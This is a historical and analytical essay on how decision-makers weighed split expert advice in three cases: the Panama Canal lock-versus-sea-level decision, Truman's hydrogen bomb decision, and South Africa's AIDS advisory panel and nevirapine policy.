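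Parsons's argument can be checked with his own side's figures. The lock canal would cost about $110 million less to build. Congress had authorised canal bonds at 2% interest, so the lock canal would save about $2.2 million a year in interest. Davis estimated that it would cost $600,000 a year more to run, which reduces the saving to $1.6 million. If one disaster would cost $110 million, a yearly risk of 1.6/110, or about 1.5%, would cancel that saving on average. On these figures, the sea-level canal was the better bargain only if disasters would strike the lock canal more than about once every 70 years.

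Opening the canal six years earlier also counts in favour of locks. If each year carried a 1.5% chance of a disaster that closed the canal for three years, the expected closures would take more than a century to add up to six years.

Nobody knew whether the yearly risk of a disaster was above or below 1.5%. A canal with a 1.5% risk would have about a 47% chance of going fifty years without a disaster, so the Soo's good record could not rule out a risk that high. Burr also objected that the Soo was a poor guide because each lock at Panama would lift ships 50% higher and some locks would stand in flights, one directly above another.

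The two sides also disagreed about how much traffic each canal could handle. The minority expected its canal to carry 80 million tons a year, but Burr thought 35 million was more likely. Ripley predicted that a sea-level canal would need widening within 15 to 25 years, while the lock canal would be large enough for 40 to 75 years.

The Chagres was a bigger problem for the majority, whose sea-level canal would run far below the river's bed. Without a dam, the river would pour into the canal. At the 1879 congress, the British engineer John Hawkshaw had put the drop at 42 feet, and at 78 feet in floods. The lock plan used the river as a water supply, provided that it could supply enough in the dry season. Abbot calculated that the river and the top four feet of the lake would together supply 2,802 cubic feet a second in the driest three months. Evaporation, leakage and other uses would take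 1,437, leaving 1,365, enough for 26 ships a day.

Both plans therefore needed a large dam. Burr called the minority's dam at Gatun "a dangerous experiment on a colossal scale", because water could seep through the loose material under it. Stearns, whom Dryden called the leading American authority on earth dams, thought it was safe. Some engineers also doubted the majority's dam at Gamboa.

The Culebra cut, where the canal crossed the hills, probably gave the minority its strongest technical argument. The floor of the lock canal would be about 40 feet above sea level and the floor of the other about 40 feet below it, a difference of 80 feet. For a cut of depth h and bottom width w, with sides that spread outwards by s feet for every foot of height, the area of the cross-section is

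wh + sh².

If the ground turns out weaker than expected, the sides have to be cut at a gentler slope, and the extra digging grows with the square of the depth. Where the lock canal's cut was 200 feet deep, the sea-level cut would be 280 feet deep, so the same mistake about the slopes would require almost twice as much extra digging. Nobody knew what slope would hold, because when the commission began work in 1904, no borings or shafts in the central section had reached sea level. Grunsky did not believe that the steep sides in either plan would stand.

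Some of the dispute was about values. Parsons said that neither a few more years nor even another $100 million mattered, because the canal would last for all time and bring an adequate return. Abbot put the quality of the route first but thought time and cost "too important to be neglected".

### How the minority plan won

The board sent its two reports to a new canal commission in January 1906. On 5 February the commission voted 5 to 1 for locks, with Admiral Mordecai Endicott dissenting. It thought the board's majority had underestimated the cost and construction time of a sea-level canal, and raised the estimates to $272 million and at least fifteen and a half years. On those figures, the lock canal would take half the time and cost a little more than half as much.

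John Stevens, the chief engineer at Panama, said he would choose locks even if the cost and time were the same. Taft agreed with the commission and expected a sea-level canal to take 18 to 20 years.

Roosevelt sent the papers to Congress on 19 February with a letter reprinted in *Presidential Addresses and State Papers*. He granted that a sea-level canal would be slightly less exposed in war, cheaper to run before interest and probably quicker for small ships. But he concluded that a lock canal would take about half as long to build, cost not much more than half as much and carry much less risk during construction. He also concluded that it would be faster for large ships, cheaper to maintain once interest was included and easier to enlarge. Most of these reasons followed those of the minority and the commission.

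He then explained away the size of the majority. The European engineers were unanimous for sea level, he wrote, partly because the great canal of the Old World was Suez, which has no locks, whereas the great canal of the New World was the Soo, a lock canal that carried three times the traffic. He was suggesting that the Europeans shared the same error. That fits Quellennec, who cited his experience at Suez, but it fits Hunter poorly, since he ran a lock canal. The engineers who favored locks could have shared an error in the same way, because Ripley was in charge of the Soo and Noble had been.

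After discounting the Europeans, Roosevelt wrote that the American engineers on the board and the commission favoured locks by more than two to one. The count was 10 to 4, but it included every member of the commission, including the governor of the Canal Zone. The commissioners had also worked from the board's two reports, so their votes were partly a judgement on the same evidence. One commissioner, Benjamin Harrod, had moved in March 1905 that the earlier commission adopt the sea-level plan.

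Roosevelt gave special weight to Stevens's opinion because Stevens would be "mainly responsible" for the canal's success and so had a personal interest in judging correctly. But an engineer in that position may also prefer the canal that is easier to finish. Stevens left before the canal was finished, and George Goethals, an Army engineer with experience of locks, replaced him in 1907.

Roosevelt's best justification was the instruction he had given the board in September 1905, before he knew how it would divide. He had told the members that a sea-level canal was preferable if it was only slightly riskier and took only a little longer, but not if it meant great hazard and indefinite delay. He had also asked for the greatest possible speed. The majority could claim that its plan met his test for a sea-level canal, because it estimated that the plan would take two years longer than the 60-foot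 lock canal, but the plan failed the test on the commission's figures. Roosevelt had to decide whose estimates to believe, and the French failure gave him some reason to distrust optimistic estimates for a sea-level canal.

A week after writing to Congress, Roosevelt told Stevens that the country should keep open the possibility of converting the canal to sea level later, according to the summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to John F. Stevens* (1906). Reversibility somewhat favoured locks, since a government could deepen a lock canal after years of use but could not recover the years spent waiting for a sea-level one. But the minority's plan, which Roosevelt had chosen, made conversion difficult because it relied on a permanent lake. Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a former chief engineer of the French works, had proposed a canal whose locks engineers could remove one by one as they dug deeper,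 but the majority had strongly condemned any lock canal meant as a temporary stage.

The Senate committee on canals backed the sea-level plan. *The Panama Canal*, a July 1906 report in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, describes the committee's fear of wartime damage to the locks and links its recommendation to the San Francisco earthquake, which happened after Roosevelt's letter. Dryden countered that the engineers who testified had favoured locks by 8 to 4. But nine of the twelve had already voted on the board or the commission, and the views of two others, Stevens and his predecessor John Wallace, were already known. The hearings therefore gave senators more arguments but almost no new expert opinions.

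Dryden also said that "only the judgment of our own people should govern". That may be a fair principle for deciding who should choose the type of canal, but it is no reason to think that a foreign engineer is wrong about a dam. On 21 June 1906 the Senate chose locks by 36 votes to 31, and the House agreed a few days later without a recorded vote.

Roosevelt spent three days at Panama in November, which he chose because it was the rainiest month, and saw the Chagres rise higher than it had in fifteen years. In *Message of The President on The Panama Canal* (1906), he said that three days were too few to judge the engineering problems, but that the visit had convinced him that Congress had been wise.

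### The Pacific dams and the review of 1909

The minority's plan placed locks at Sosa Hill, on the Pacific shore, with earth dams on either side. Burr had warned the Senate that these dams would stand on slippery mud and that the earth might be "pushed out bodily". When workers began to pile up the fill, it sank and pushed the mud sideways. The builders abandoned the dams and moved the locks about four miles inland to Miraflores.

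Grunsky thought this proved the dams ill-advised. Seven engineers who visited the canal with Taft in early 1909 disagreed. In their report, published with Roosevelt's *Special Message* (1909), they explained that the workers had piled the material too steeply and that stable dams were possible on the same site. They understood that the move was made mainly for military reasons, because locks on the shore would be exposed to enemy guns. Two of the seven, Stearns and Randolph, had signed the minority report that proposed the dams, so they were partly judging their own design. Burr was right about how the mud would behave, but that does not prove that no dam could have stood there. Even if none could have, the mistake was correctable, at a cost the reviewers put at at least $10 million.

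A failure of the Gatun dam could have caused far more damage. The seven reviewers unanimously found the dam safe, and even recommended making it 20 feet lower. In January 1909, when work on the dam had barely begun, Grunsky wrote that fears about water flowing under it were far-fetched. His opinion is better evidence than the reviewers' because he still doubted that the country had been right to reject the sea-level canal.

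Roosevelt told Congress that the review settled which type of canal to build. But no member of the 1905 majority had signed it, and it was mainly about whether to change plans in 1909, after crews had done a great deal of work that a sea-level canal would waste. The seven engineers could be right that switching was a mistake even if the original choice had been wrong.

### What the finished canal can prove

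The canal cost far more than the minority had predicted. In 1909 Goethals expected a total of $360 million. The minority's estimate of $140 million had left out $50 million paid to the French companies and about $27 million for sanitation and government. On a comparable basis the estimate was $217 million, which Goethals's figure exceeded by $143 million, or 66%. Invention & Technology's *Seaway To Nowhere* gives a round figure of $400 million for the eventual cost.

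A rough estimate suggests that the lock canal's overrun weakened the majority's case at least as much as the minority's. The reviewers attributed nearly half the overrun to improvements such as larger locks and a wider channel, and most of the rest to higher wages and prices, shorter working days and better housing, which would have raised the cost of either canal. If that second part was about $75 million, it added about 54% to the minority's construction estimate. A similar increase in the majority's $250 million estimate, plus the same $77 million, would have taken the sea-level canal to about $460 million. Without that increase the total is $327 million, which is less than the lock canal cost but leaves out the higher wages and prices that the sea-level canal would also have faced.

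By the end of 1908 American crews had removed about 60 million cubic yards of material. The commission then expected the lock canal to require a total of 142 million, excluding French work, whereas the board had estimated 231 million for a sea-level canal. Slides had already begun. One at Las Cascadas in April 1908 set about 100,000 cubic yards moving and reached 230 feet back from the edge of the cut, even though it started in the dry season. By early 1909 the engineers had flattened many of the slopes, as Grunsky had expected. They had also decided to widen the bottom of the Culebra cut from 200 to 300 feet, partly because a slide was less likely to block a wider channel. A sea-level canal would have required cutting 80 feet deeper through the same hills.

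The canal opened a little over eight years after Congress chose locks. A sea-level canal begun at the same time would have opened in 1918 or 1919 by the majority's estimate, around the end of 1921 by the commission's, and between 1924 and 1926 by Taft's.

The canal's success proves that a lock canal at Panama could work. Most of the majority had never denied this, and Quellennec had said expressly that a lock canal was practicable. Suppose a lock canal had an 80% chance of working well if a sea-level canal was the better choice, and a 95% chance if it was not. Someone who started with even odds and then saw the lock canal succeed should still give the majority about a 46% chance of having been right. The success is strong evidence against only the strongest objections, such as Burr's to the Gatun dam.

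Later interest in a sea-level canal doesn't settle the question either. *Deep Cut* describes how the idea returned in the 1960s, when the existing canal was ageing. The Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission examined several routes, including one in eastern Panama and another in western Colombia that engineers would have dug with nuclear explosives. No government built any of them, but deciding whether to add a second canal, with new technology and the old canal still working, was very different from the choice in 1906.

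Given what was known in 1906, the choice of locks was probably sound. Both designs were feasible, but the sea-level canal depended more heavily on untested slopes, and an attempt to build one had already ruined a company. The risk of a lock disaster was a serious objection, but the majority could not show that the risk was large enough to justify the extra cost and delay of a sea-level canal. Roosevelt's argument about foreign engineers added little. He had better grounds for rejecting the view that a few more years did not matter, because it was up to him and Congress to decide how long to wait.

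## The hydrogen bomb, 1949-1950

Unlike Roosevelt, who accepted one of his engineers' two plans, President Harry Truman rejected the advice of both the majority and the minority of a scientific committee in January 1950. All eight members who attended the committee's meeting had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever other countries did, and two wanted it to do so only if the Soviet Union made a similar pledge.

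The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American nuclear monopoly. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, which officials called "the Super", would use a fission explosion to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. American scientists had worked on the theory for seven years, at low priority, without finding a usable design. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, urged his colleagues to pursue the Super with an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. They referred the proposal to their outside advisers, a committee of nine scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

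### What the advisers agreed on

The General Advisory Committee (1949) completed its report on 30 October. It had three parts, which all eight members present supported, and two annexes with their separate recommendations. In the technical part, the members thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they warned that only exploding a device could show whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests to find a workable design or to rule the weapon out.

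The Super design then known would almost certainly need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium. Reactors make tritium with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium, so building the Super would leave less plutonium for atomic bombs. The committee wanted a new project to produce neutrons, but the majority asked the AEC to make clear that this project was not a step towards the Super. The members supported "boosters", which are fission bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to work more efficiently. They also wanted more tactical atomic weapons, so they were not opposing nuclear arms or fusion research in general.

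Once a bomb ignited, adding cheap deuterium could make it as large as its carrier allowed. The majority annex described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. These figures match the usual rule for blast, in which the radius of damage grows with the cube root of the energy:

area ∝ energy^(2/3).

A bomb with a thousand times the energy therefore damages only a hundred times the area, so a hundred ordinary bombs could damage the same area with a tenth of the energy. This helps explain why the committee could not say whether the Super would be a cheaper way to destroy a given area.

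### The two annexes

James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others also signed. Their moral argument was that using the bomb would mean deciding to "slaughter a vast number of civilians". They also argued on strategic grounds that the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States, that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They hoped American restraint would set an example, and concluded that a super bomb "should never be produced".

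Their annex was more pessimistic than the technical report. It called the weapon "by no means certain", whereas the report gave it a better than even chance. Both descriptions fit a 60% chance, but a reader who saw only the annex would probably have guessed a lower figure.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon more harshly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their recommendation was less absolute. They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to join a pledge against one. The committee's joint report described this as making the American commitment conditional on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted to try to "outlaw the thing before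 it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

The two groups may have been closer than their annexes suggest. At the same 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that committee members had told the AEC in person that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. But Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* also reports that he admitted the annex had said "never". If he remembered correctly, anyone who relied on the written report would have thought the majority more rigid than it was.

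### The commissioners and the case for building

The five commissioners also disagreed, splitting 3 to 2 against building the hydrogen bomb. On 9 November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a joint memorandum (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). All five accepted eleven technical premises, including that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time, and that the bomb might not greatly increase American retaliatory power by 1956. Their split must therefore have been mainly about strategy and values.

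One shared premise soon proved wrong. The memorandum warned that as few as ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss (1949) reported that further studies had raised the number to many hundreds. The AEC could correct this mistake within weeks because it concerned a fact, but no study could have settled whether the Soviet government would copy American restraint.

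| Advisers | Recommendation | If the Soviet Union went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Six committee members | Renounce the bomb unconditionally | Rely on atomic bombs |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it if others will | Condition not met, but atomic bombs adequate for retaliation |
| Lilienthal, Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth | Announce a decision not to build it now | Smyth suggested an early review if new talks failed |
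| Gordon Dean and Strauss | Hold secret talks, then build if they fail | Build it |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it is feasible | Soviet monopoly "intolerable" |

Fermi, Rabi, Dean and Strauss all proposed approaching the Soviet Union before a final decision, so the two pairs had more in common than the headcounts suggest. But in his letter of 25 November, Strauss no longer proposed talks and recommended building the bomb as fast as possible. He argued that the United States must be as well armed as any possible enemy, that the Soviet effort might already be far advanced, and that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds.

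Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss replied to this kind of argument that if the United States publicly renounced the bomb and then changed its mind during a crisis, other countries might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth's point holds for a quiet delay, but most of the opponents wanted a public promise, which would have been hard to reverse.

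Edward Teller, the bomb's best-known scientific advocate, had written to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, agreed that American restraint would not stop others. They thought the bomb might deter war and said the military case "decisively" outweighed any social, psychological or moral objection.

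### Truman's decision

On 19 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to two presidents, described their work in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly at the first meeting that Acheson went back and forth between them instead. Acheson also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. According to Bundy, neither man ever gave a solid reason for expecting it.

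By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". Newspapers had begun to discuss the bomb, and Truman wanted to act before they forced him to. Acheson wrote a compromise that recommended going ahead. To satisfy Johnson, he removed a paragraph that would have postponed the decision on development, and he added a wider review of military and foreign policy to satisfy Lilienthal. That review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which quotes a document raising the concern that a programme to test feasibility might prejudge the larger decisions.

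The three men met Truman on 31 January. He cut short Lilienthal's objections and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his visitors nodded, he said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. An assistant to Acheson gave this account, which he probably heard from Acheson soon afterwards.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to the summary of his letter to Lilienthal in *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files. Box 177*, he also ordered work to determine whether the bomb was feasible, at a pace that the AEC and the Defense Department would set together. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

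### The tests of 1951-1955

The committee had been right to doubt the known design. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that, as of August 1950, scientists still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small fission explosion could ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel.

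| Date | Country | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First test of the Teller-Ulam design, 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Single-stage device, about 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | More practical Teller-Ulam bomb, 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First two-stage bomb, over a megaton |

In 1949 the committee forecast a better than even chance of success within five years, and the American test came three years later, in 1952. The forecast was about a concerted effort rather than one particular design, so success through a new idea supports it. The Soviet test of 1953 yielded less than the half megaton that an ordinary American fission bomb had produced in November 1952.

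### York's argument that waiting was safe

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory in the 1950s, used these dates in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the majority's advice. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, and so would have had its half-megaton bomb by the time of the Soviet test in August 1953. That test would have set off an American crash programme. If the programme had taken as long as the real one, the first American hydrogen bomb would have exploded in April 1956. York thought September 1955 was possible, because computers had improved and work on boosters would have continued.

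In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its two-stage bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have been at most about five months behind. That delay would have mattered little, because turning a successful test into a large number of weapons takes much longer, and the United States had more production capacity and a large stock of atomic bombs. He thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, since there would have been no American test to show that a better design existed.

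Soviet records that became public after York's account only partly support his more hopeful forecast. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov (1996) describes how the American explosion of March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed. They found their own version within about two months. But some of them had begun looking for a two-stage design before the American test of 1952, and two had sketched one in January 1954. They had also just abandoned the older design after proving that it could not work. They might well have found the answer without American help, though perhaps later. This does not affect York's worst case, which already assumes no delay in the Soviet programme.

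Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it would never have had time to catch up. Bundy called that "almost surely nonsense" and accepted York's technical argument, but he thought York's argument failed politically, because an apparent Soviet breakthrough after an American renunciation would have severely damaged any president. That prediction is fair, but damage to a president is a weaker reason to build a bomb than danger to the country. Dean made a better version of the political objection in 1949, warning that renouncing the bomb might shake Western European allies' confidence.

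Hindsight is a bigger problem for York, because he knew when the Soviet Union had tested each device and Truman did not. In November 1949 Strauss thought that a hydrogen bomb might take only about two years to develop and that the Soviet Union might have started years earlier. York therefore shows that waiting would probably have been safe, but not that Truman should have been confident of it. The argument that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation did not depend on those dates, but secrecy made it hard to check. Even George Kennan, a senior State Department official who advised on the issue, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

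### How much authority the physicists had

The AEC asked about the bomb's physics, whether the nation would use it, and what its military value would be. Strauss thought that the Commission was competent to advise on feasibility, the materials required and timing, and that the Defense and State Departments should judge the rest. He still gave his own opinion of the bomb's military value.

The physicists' knowledge bore on the moral question. Fermi and Rabi argued that the weapon would have an advantage over atomic bombs only if it was at least a hundred times as powerful. A bomb that powerful, they said, would destroy at least 150 square miles, too large an area to contain only a military target. If that was right, building the bomb meant preparing to kill civilians in huge numbers. Strauss disagreed because he thought an army might be spread over an area that large.

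The technical premise was weaker than either side realised. The committee had seen no chance that smaller hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to fission weapons. But Goncharov writes that the two-stage design made efficient weapons of very different kinds possible, and both countries later built many with yields far below a megaton. This disproved the claim that every useful hydrogen bomb would have to be enormous, but it did not undermine the moral case against the largest bombs.

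Expertise in physics could not settle whether a country may threaten to destroy a city to protect its own, so the committee's unanimity on that question carried little weight. Nor was it good evidence of what physicists in general believed. York described Oppenheimer as the group's natural leader, whose views helped set the tone of its reports, while Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were campaigning for the bomb outside it. The Joint Chiefs had no special authority either when they declared that military needs outweighed moral objections. Smyth was unusually frank about this. After eight years of thinking about such questions, he told Truman that he was "keenly aware" of his lack of special competence.

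The committee handled the problem better than most panels by keeping its technical account separate from its recommendations, a practice reformers later tried to turn into a formal procedure. Truman could therefore accept its estimate of the odds of success and still reject its advice. But the commissioners had warned him that a crash programme would need the scientific community's support, which gave him a practical reason to take the scientists' moral views seriously.

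### Advice that depends on a rival

Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, but his advisers already agreed on that. He needed to know whether the Soviet Union would build it whatever the United States did, and how much harm would follow if only the Soviet Union had it. The Joint Chiefs answered that the Soviet Union would build it regardless, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. The majority hoped that an American example might change Soviet behaviour, but also argued that the United States could retaliate well enough without the Super. The argument about retaliation is more useful to a decision-maker because it holds even if the rival cannot be trusted.

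The evidence on Soviet behaviour is mixed. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders had taken information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, though that effort was small at the time, and had added a second team of theorists in response. This suggests that their beliefs about the United States affected their decisions, but also that they might not have believed a promise of restraint. Within four days of Truman's decision, a Soviet committee met to discuss speeding up the country's programme.

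Suppose restraint has a probability p of preventing both countries from building the bomb, which would bring a gain G. Otherwise, it gives the rival a head start, which causes a loss D. Restraint is worth trying when pG is greater than (1 − p)D. York thought p was well below one half. If it was 10%, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. York believed this condition was easily met, because D was small in his reconstruction and he thought avoiding such weapons would have been an enormous benefit. The Joint Chiefs thought D was intolerable and p was zero, in which case no gain could justify restraint.

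A conditional offer, such as the one Fermi and Rabi proposed, would have reduced D. The United States could have continued its theoretical work during the talks and gone ahead if the Soviet Union refused. Bundy argued that their idea was very close to a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which either country could have monitored from outside the other's territory. He thought that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that nobody gave him this one. That seems right. A programme to find out whether the bomb would work was reasonable in January 1950, given the uncertainty about Soviet progress, but a few months of talks would have done little harm.

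The offer might still have failed. The Soviet Union had rejected earlier plans for international control, and Oppenheimer warned Kennan that the government would not approve a less binding plan in time to affect the decision. A ban would also have needed to distinguish a hydrogen bomb from a boosted fission bomb, which the committee wanted to test in 1951. The Soviet device of 1953 fell between the two. Officials never worked through these difficulties, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal further.

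## AIDS treatment in South Africa, 1999-2003

In 2000 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, convened a panel that split over whether the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) causes AIDS. This was a dispute about fact, whereas Truman's advisers had agreed on most of the physics and disagreed about strategy and morals. Mbeki gave the small minority of scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS far more weight than they had in their field, and they were wrong. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 330,000 people died because his government failed to provide AIDS drugs.

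### What researchers knew by 2000

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that the immune system needs to fight infections. By 2000, several different kinds of evidence showed that HIV causes AIDS. The Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001) heard much of this evidence from two of its South African members, Carolyn Williamson and Lynn Morris. Haemophiliacs who received blood contaminated with HIV developed AIDS, while those who received clean blood did not. Laboratory and health workers who were accidentally infected with HIV lost CD4 cells and fell ill. Macaques developed AIDS after researchers injected them with a cloned copy of a closely related monkey virus. In one study of infected people, 62% of those with the most virus in their blood had AIDS within five years, compared with 8% of those with the least.

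Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from copying itself. Researchers had tested the first of them, AZT, against a placebo in AIDS patients in the 1980s, and a 1997 trial showed the benefit of combining three drugs. Other researchers had tested whether the drugs could stop mothers from infecting their babies. In the trials cited in the Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel's *Recommendations*, AZT reduced transmission by 37% to 67%, with no serious side effects in children followed to age four. A Ugandan trial found that nevirapine, which requires only one dose for the mother and one for the baby, reduced transmission by 48% compared with AZT. Researchers were still unsure how best to use nevirapine, because they worried that a single dose might make the virus resistant and that breastfeeding might later infect babies whom the drug had protected at birth.

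The best-known dissenter, Peter Duesberg, had spent 30 years studying retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. He believed that HIV was harmless and that recreational drugs and AZT itself caused AIDS. He argued that retroviruses do not kill the cells they infect, and that a dangerous virus would cause disease within days, not after ten years. Some of his allies added malnutrition and parasites to explain AIDS in Africa.

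The dissenters disagreed with one another. Valender Turner argued that nobody had properly isolated HIV. Roberto Giraldo thought the AIDS epidemic was worse than mainstream scientists believed, whereas David Rasnick thought AIDS did not exist and would disappear if governments banned HIV tests and antiretroviral drugs. Counting the dissenters together therefore overstates the support for any one of their theories.

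### How a third of the seats went to dissenters

Mbeki announced in 1999 that the government would not provide AZT, which he called dangerous. According to POZ's *An International Incident*, he later said he had discovered the dissenters on the internet. *Mono-Causal and Multi-Causal Theories of Disease* offers the charitable explanation that he wanted to know why AIDS was so much more common in southern Africa than in the West and how poverty contributed to it. These were reasonable questions. Luc Montagnier, whose group had isolated the virus in 1983, told the panel that HIV alone could not easily explain the regional differences. But malnutrition can worsen a viral disease without replacing the virus as its cause.

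The government searched worldwide for panellists who would represent "all points of view", and 32 met in Pretoria in May 2000. Reports differ on how many were dissenters. Sidley (2000), in *Mbeki appoints team to look at cause of AIDS*, wrote that at least half disputed orthodox views. An anonymous mainstream member counted about 10 dissenters among 26 people in a diary published by the Mail & Guardian as *All the president's scientists* (2000). *Folly or Grace?*, an account sympathetic to the dissenters, lists 11 critics of the HIV explanation, but one of them, Joseph Sonnabend, accepted that HIV causes AIDS and wanted more attention to poverty. The other ten made up a third of the 30 non-facilitators at the first meeting.

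The dissenters' share of the panel is almost no guide to opinion in the field. Suppose that 1% of AIDS researchers rejected HIV as the cause, which is probably an overestimate. A random sample of 30 would include ten or more dissenters about once in four trillion draws. By Goldman's reasoning, organisers who set out to include both camps would have chosen the same people whether the dissenters were right or wrong, so the dissenters' presence on the panel added no evidence for their view.

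Inviting known opponents can still be useful if the aim is to hear their arguments. Five of the thirteen engineers on the Panama Canal board had also taken sides beforehand. But outsiders may mistake the panel for a representative sample of the field. IOL's *Scientists tread fine line ahead of summit* described "roughly even numbers" of dissenters and mainstream scientists, and a reader could easily have concluded that scientists as a whole were evenly divided.

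The panel soon split into two groups. According to the diary, both resisted pressure to report only what they agreed on. For example, they might all have agreed that AIDS drugs have side effects but not that the drugs help patients, and a government that read only the first point would have withheld the drugs. The diarist also wrote that the press office had removed Jerry Coovadia, a prominent South African scientist, from the list of speakers at the second meeting. The diary is openly partisan, but if this is true, the government was influencing the panel's debate as well as its membership.

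Few mainstream members joined the government's internet debate between the meetings. The diarist wrote that most of them considered it a waste of time. That was understandable, but it left many of the dissenters' postings unanswered, which would have misled a layperson who judged the two sides by their replies.

### The Durban Declaration and the panel's report

In July 2000 *Nature* published the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed it, including 11 Nobel laureates, according to the Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (2000). Coovadia said that 160 South African scientists had signed, making up most of the country's HIV researchers, according to Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000).

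The declaration listed only people who agreed with it, and its 5,000 signatories had read much of the same research, so their signatures were much weaker evidence about AIDS than 5,000 independent expert opinions would have been. But the declaration did correct the impression that the field was evenly divided.

The panel's report, dated March 2001, contained two sets of recommendations.

| Issue | Members who accepted HIV as the cause | Members who rejected it |
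|---|---|---|
| HIV testing | Offer it to all women of childbearing age | Suspend it until someone proves its relevance |
| Antiretroviral drugs | Give AZT in pregnancy where resources allow, and write guidelines for treating patients | Never give them to AIDS patients |
| Prevention | Safer sex, safer blood and less transmission from mother to child | Better food and sanitation, "detoxification" through massage or yoga, and research into herbs such as garlic |

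Khotso Mokhele, who wrote the Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel's report, deliberately avoided judging the arguments. In its *Conclusion*, he explained that the meetings had not allowed the detailed argument needed to settle scientific differences, and that some questions, such as how HIV depletes CD4 cells, needed research instead of debate. That question was open, but scientists could know that HIV causes AIDS without knowing the full mechanism, just as doctors knew that smoking causes cancer long before they understood how. By giving both sets of advice equal standing, the report made it harder for readers to tell open questions from settled ones.

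The government did not adopt the dissenters' programme. The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, acknowledged that the panel had not reached a consensus and said that existing AIDS policy would continue. Mbeki had rejected AZT before the panel existed, so it can't have caused that decision. The panel probably did more to prolong official doubt than to create it.

### Nevirapine and the Constitutional Court

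South Africa registered nevirapine in 1998, and in January 2001 the World Health Organization approved it for preventing HIV transmission at birth, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Health versus Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The government could have had the drug free for five years. Instead, it restricted nevirapine to pilot sites and planned to wait a year before opening them, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others*.

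The choice should have been easy even for a president who treated the panel's headcount as odds and gave the dissenters a one-third chance of being right. Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that about 60,000 South African babies caught HIV from their mothers each year. If nevirapine reached 55% of infected mothers and prevented 47% of the infections among their babies, there would be about 15,500 fewer infections a year. With a two-thirds chance that the mainstream was right, the expected reduction is still more than 10,000. The dissenters called withholding the drug safer, but they had no trial showing that single doses did nearly that much harm.

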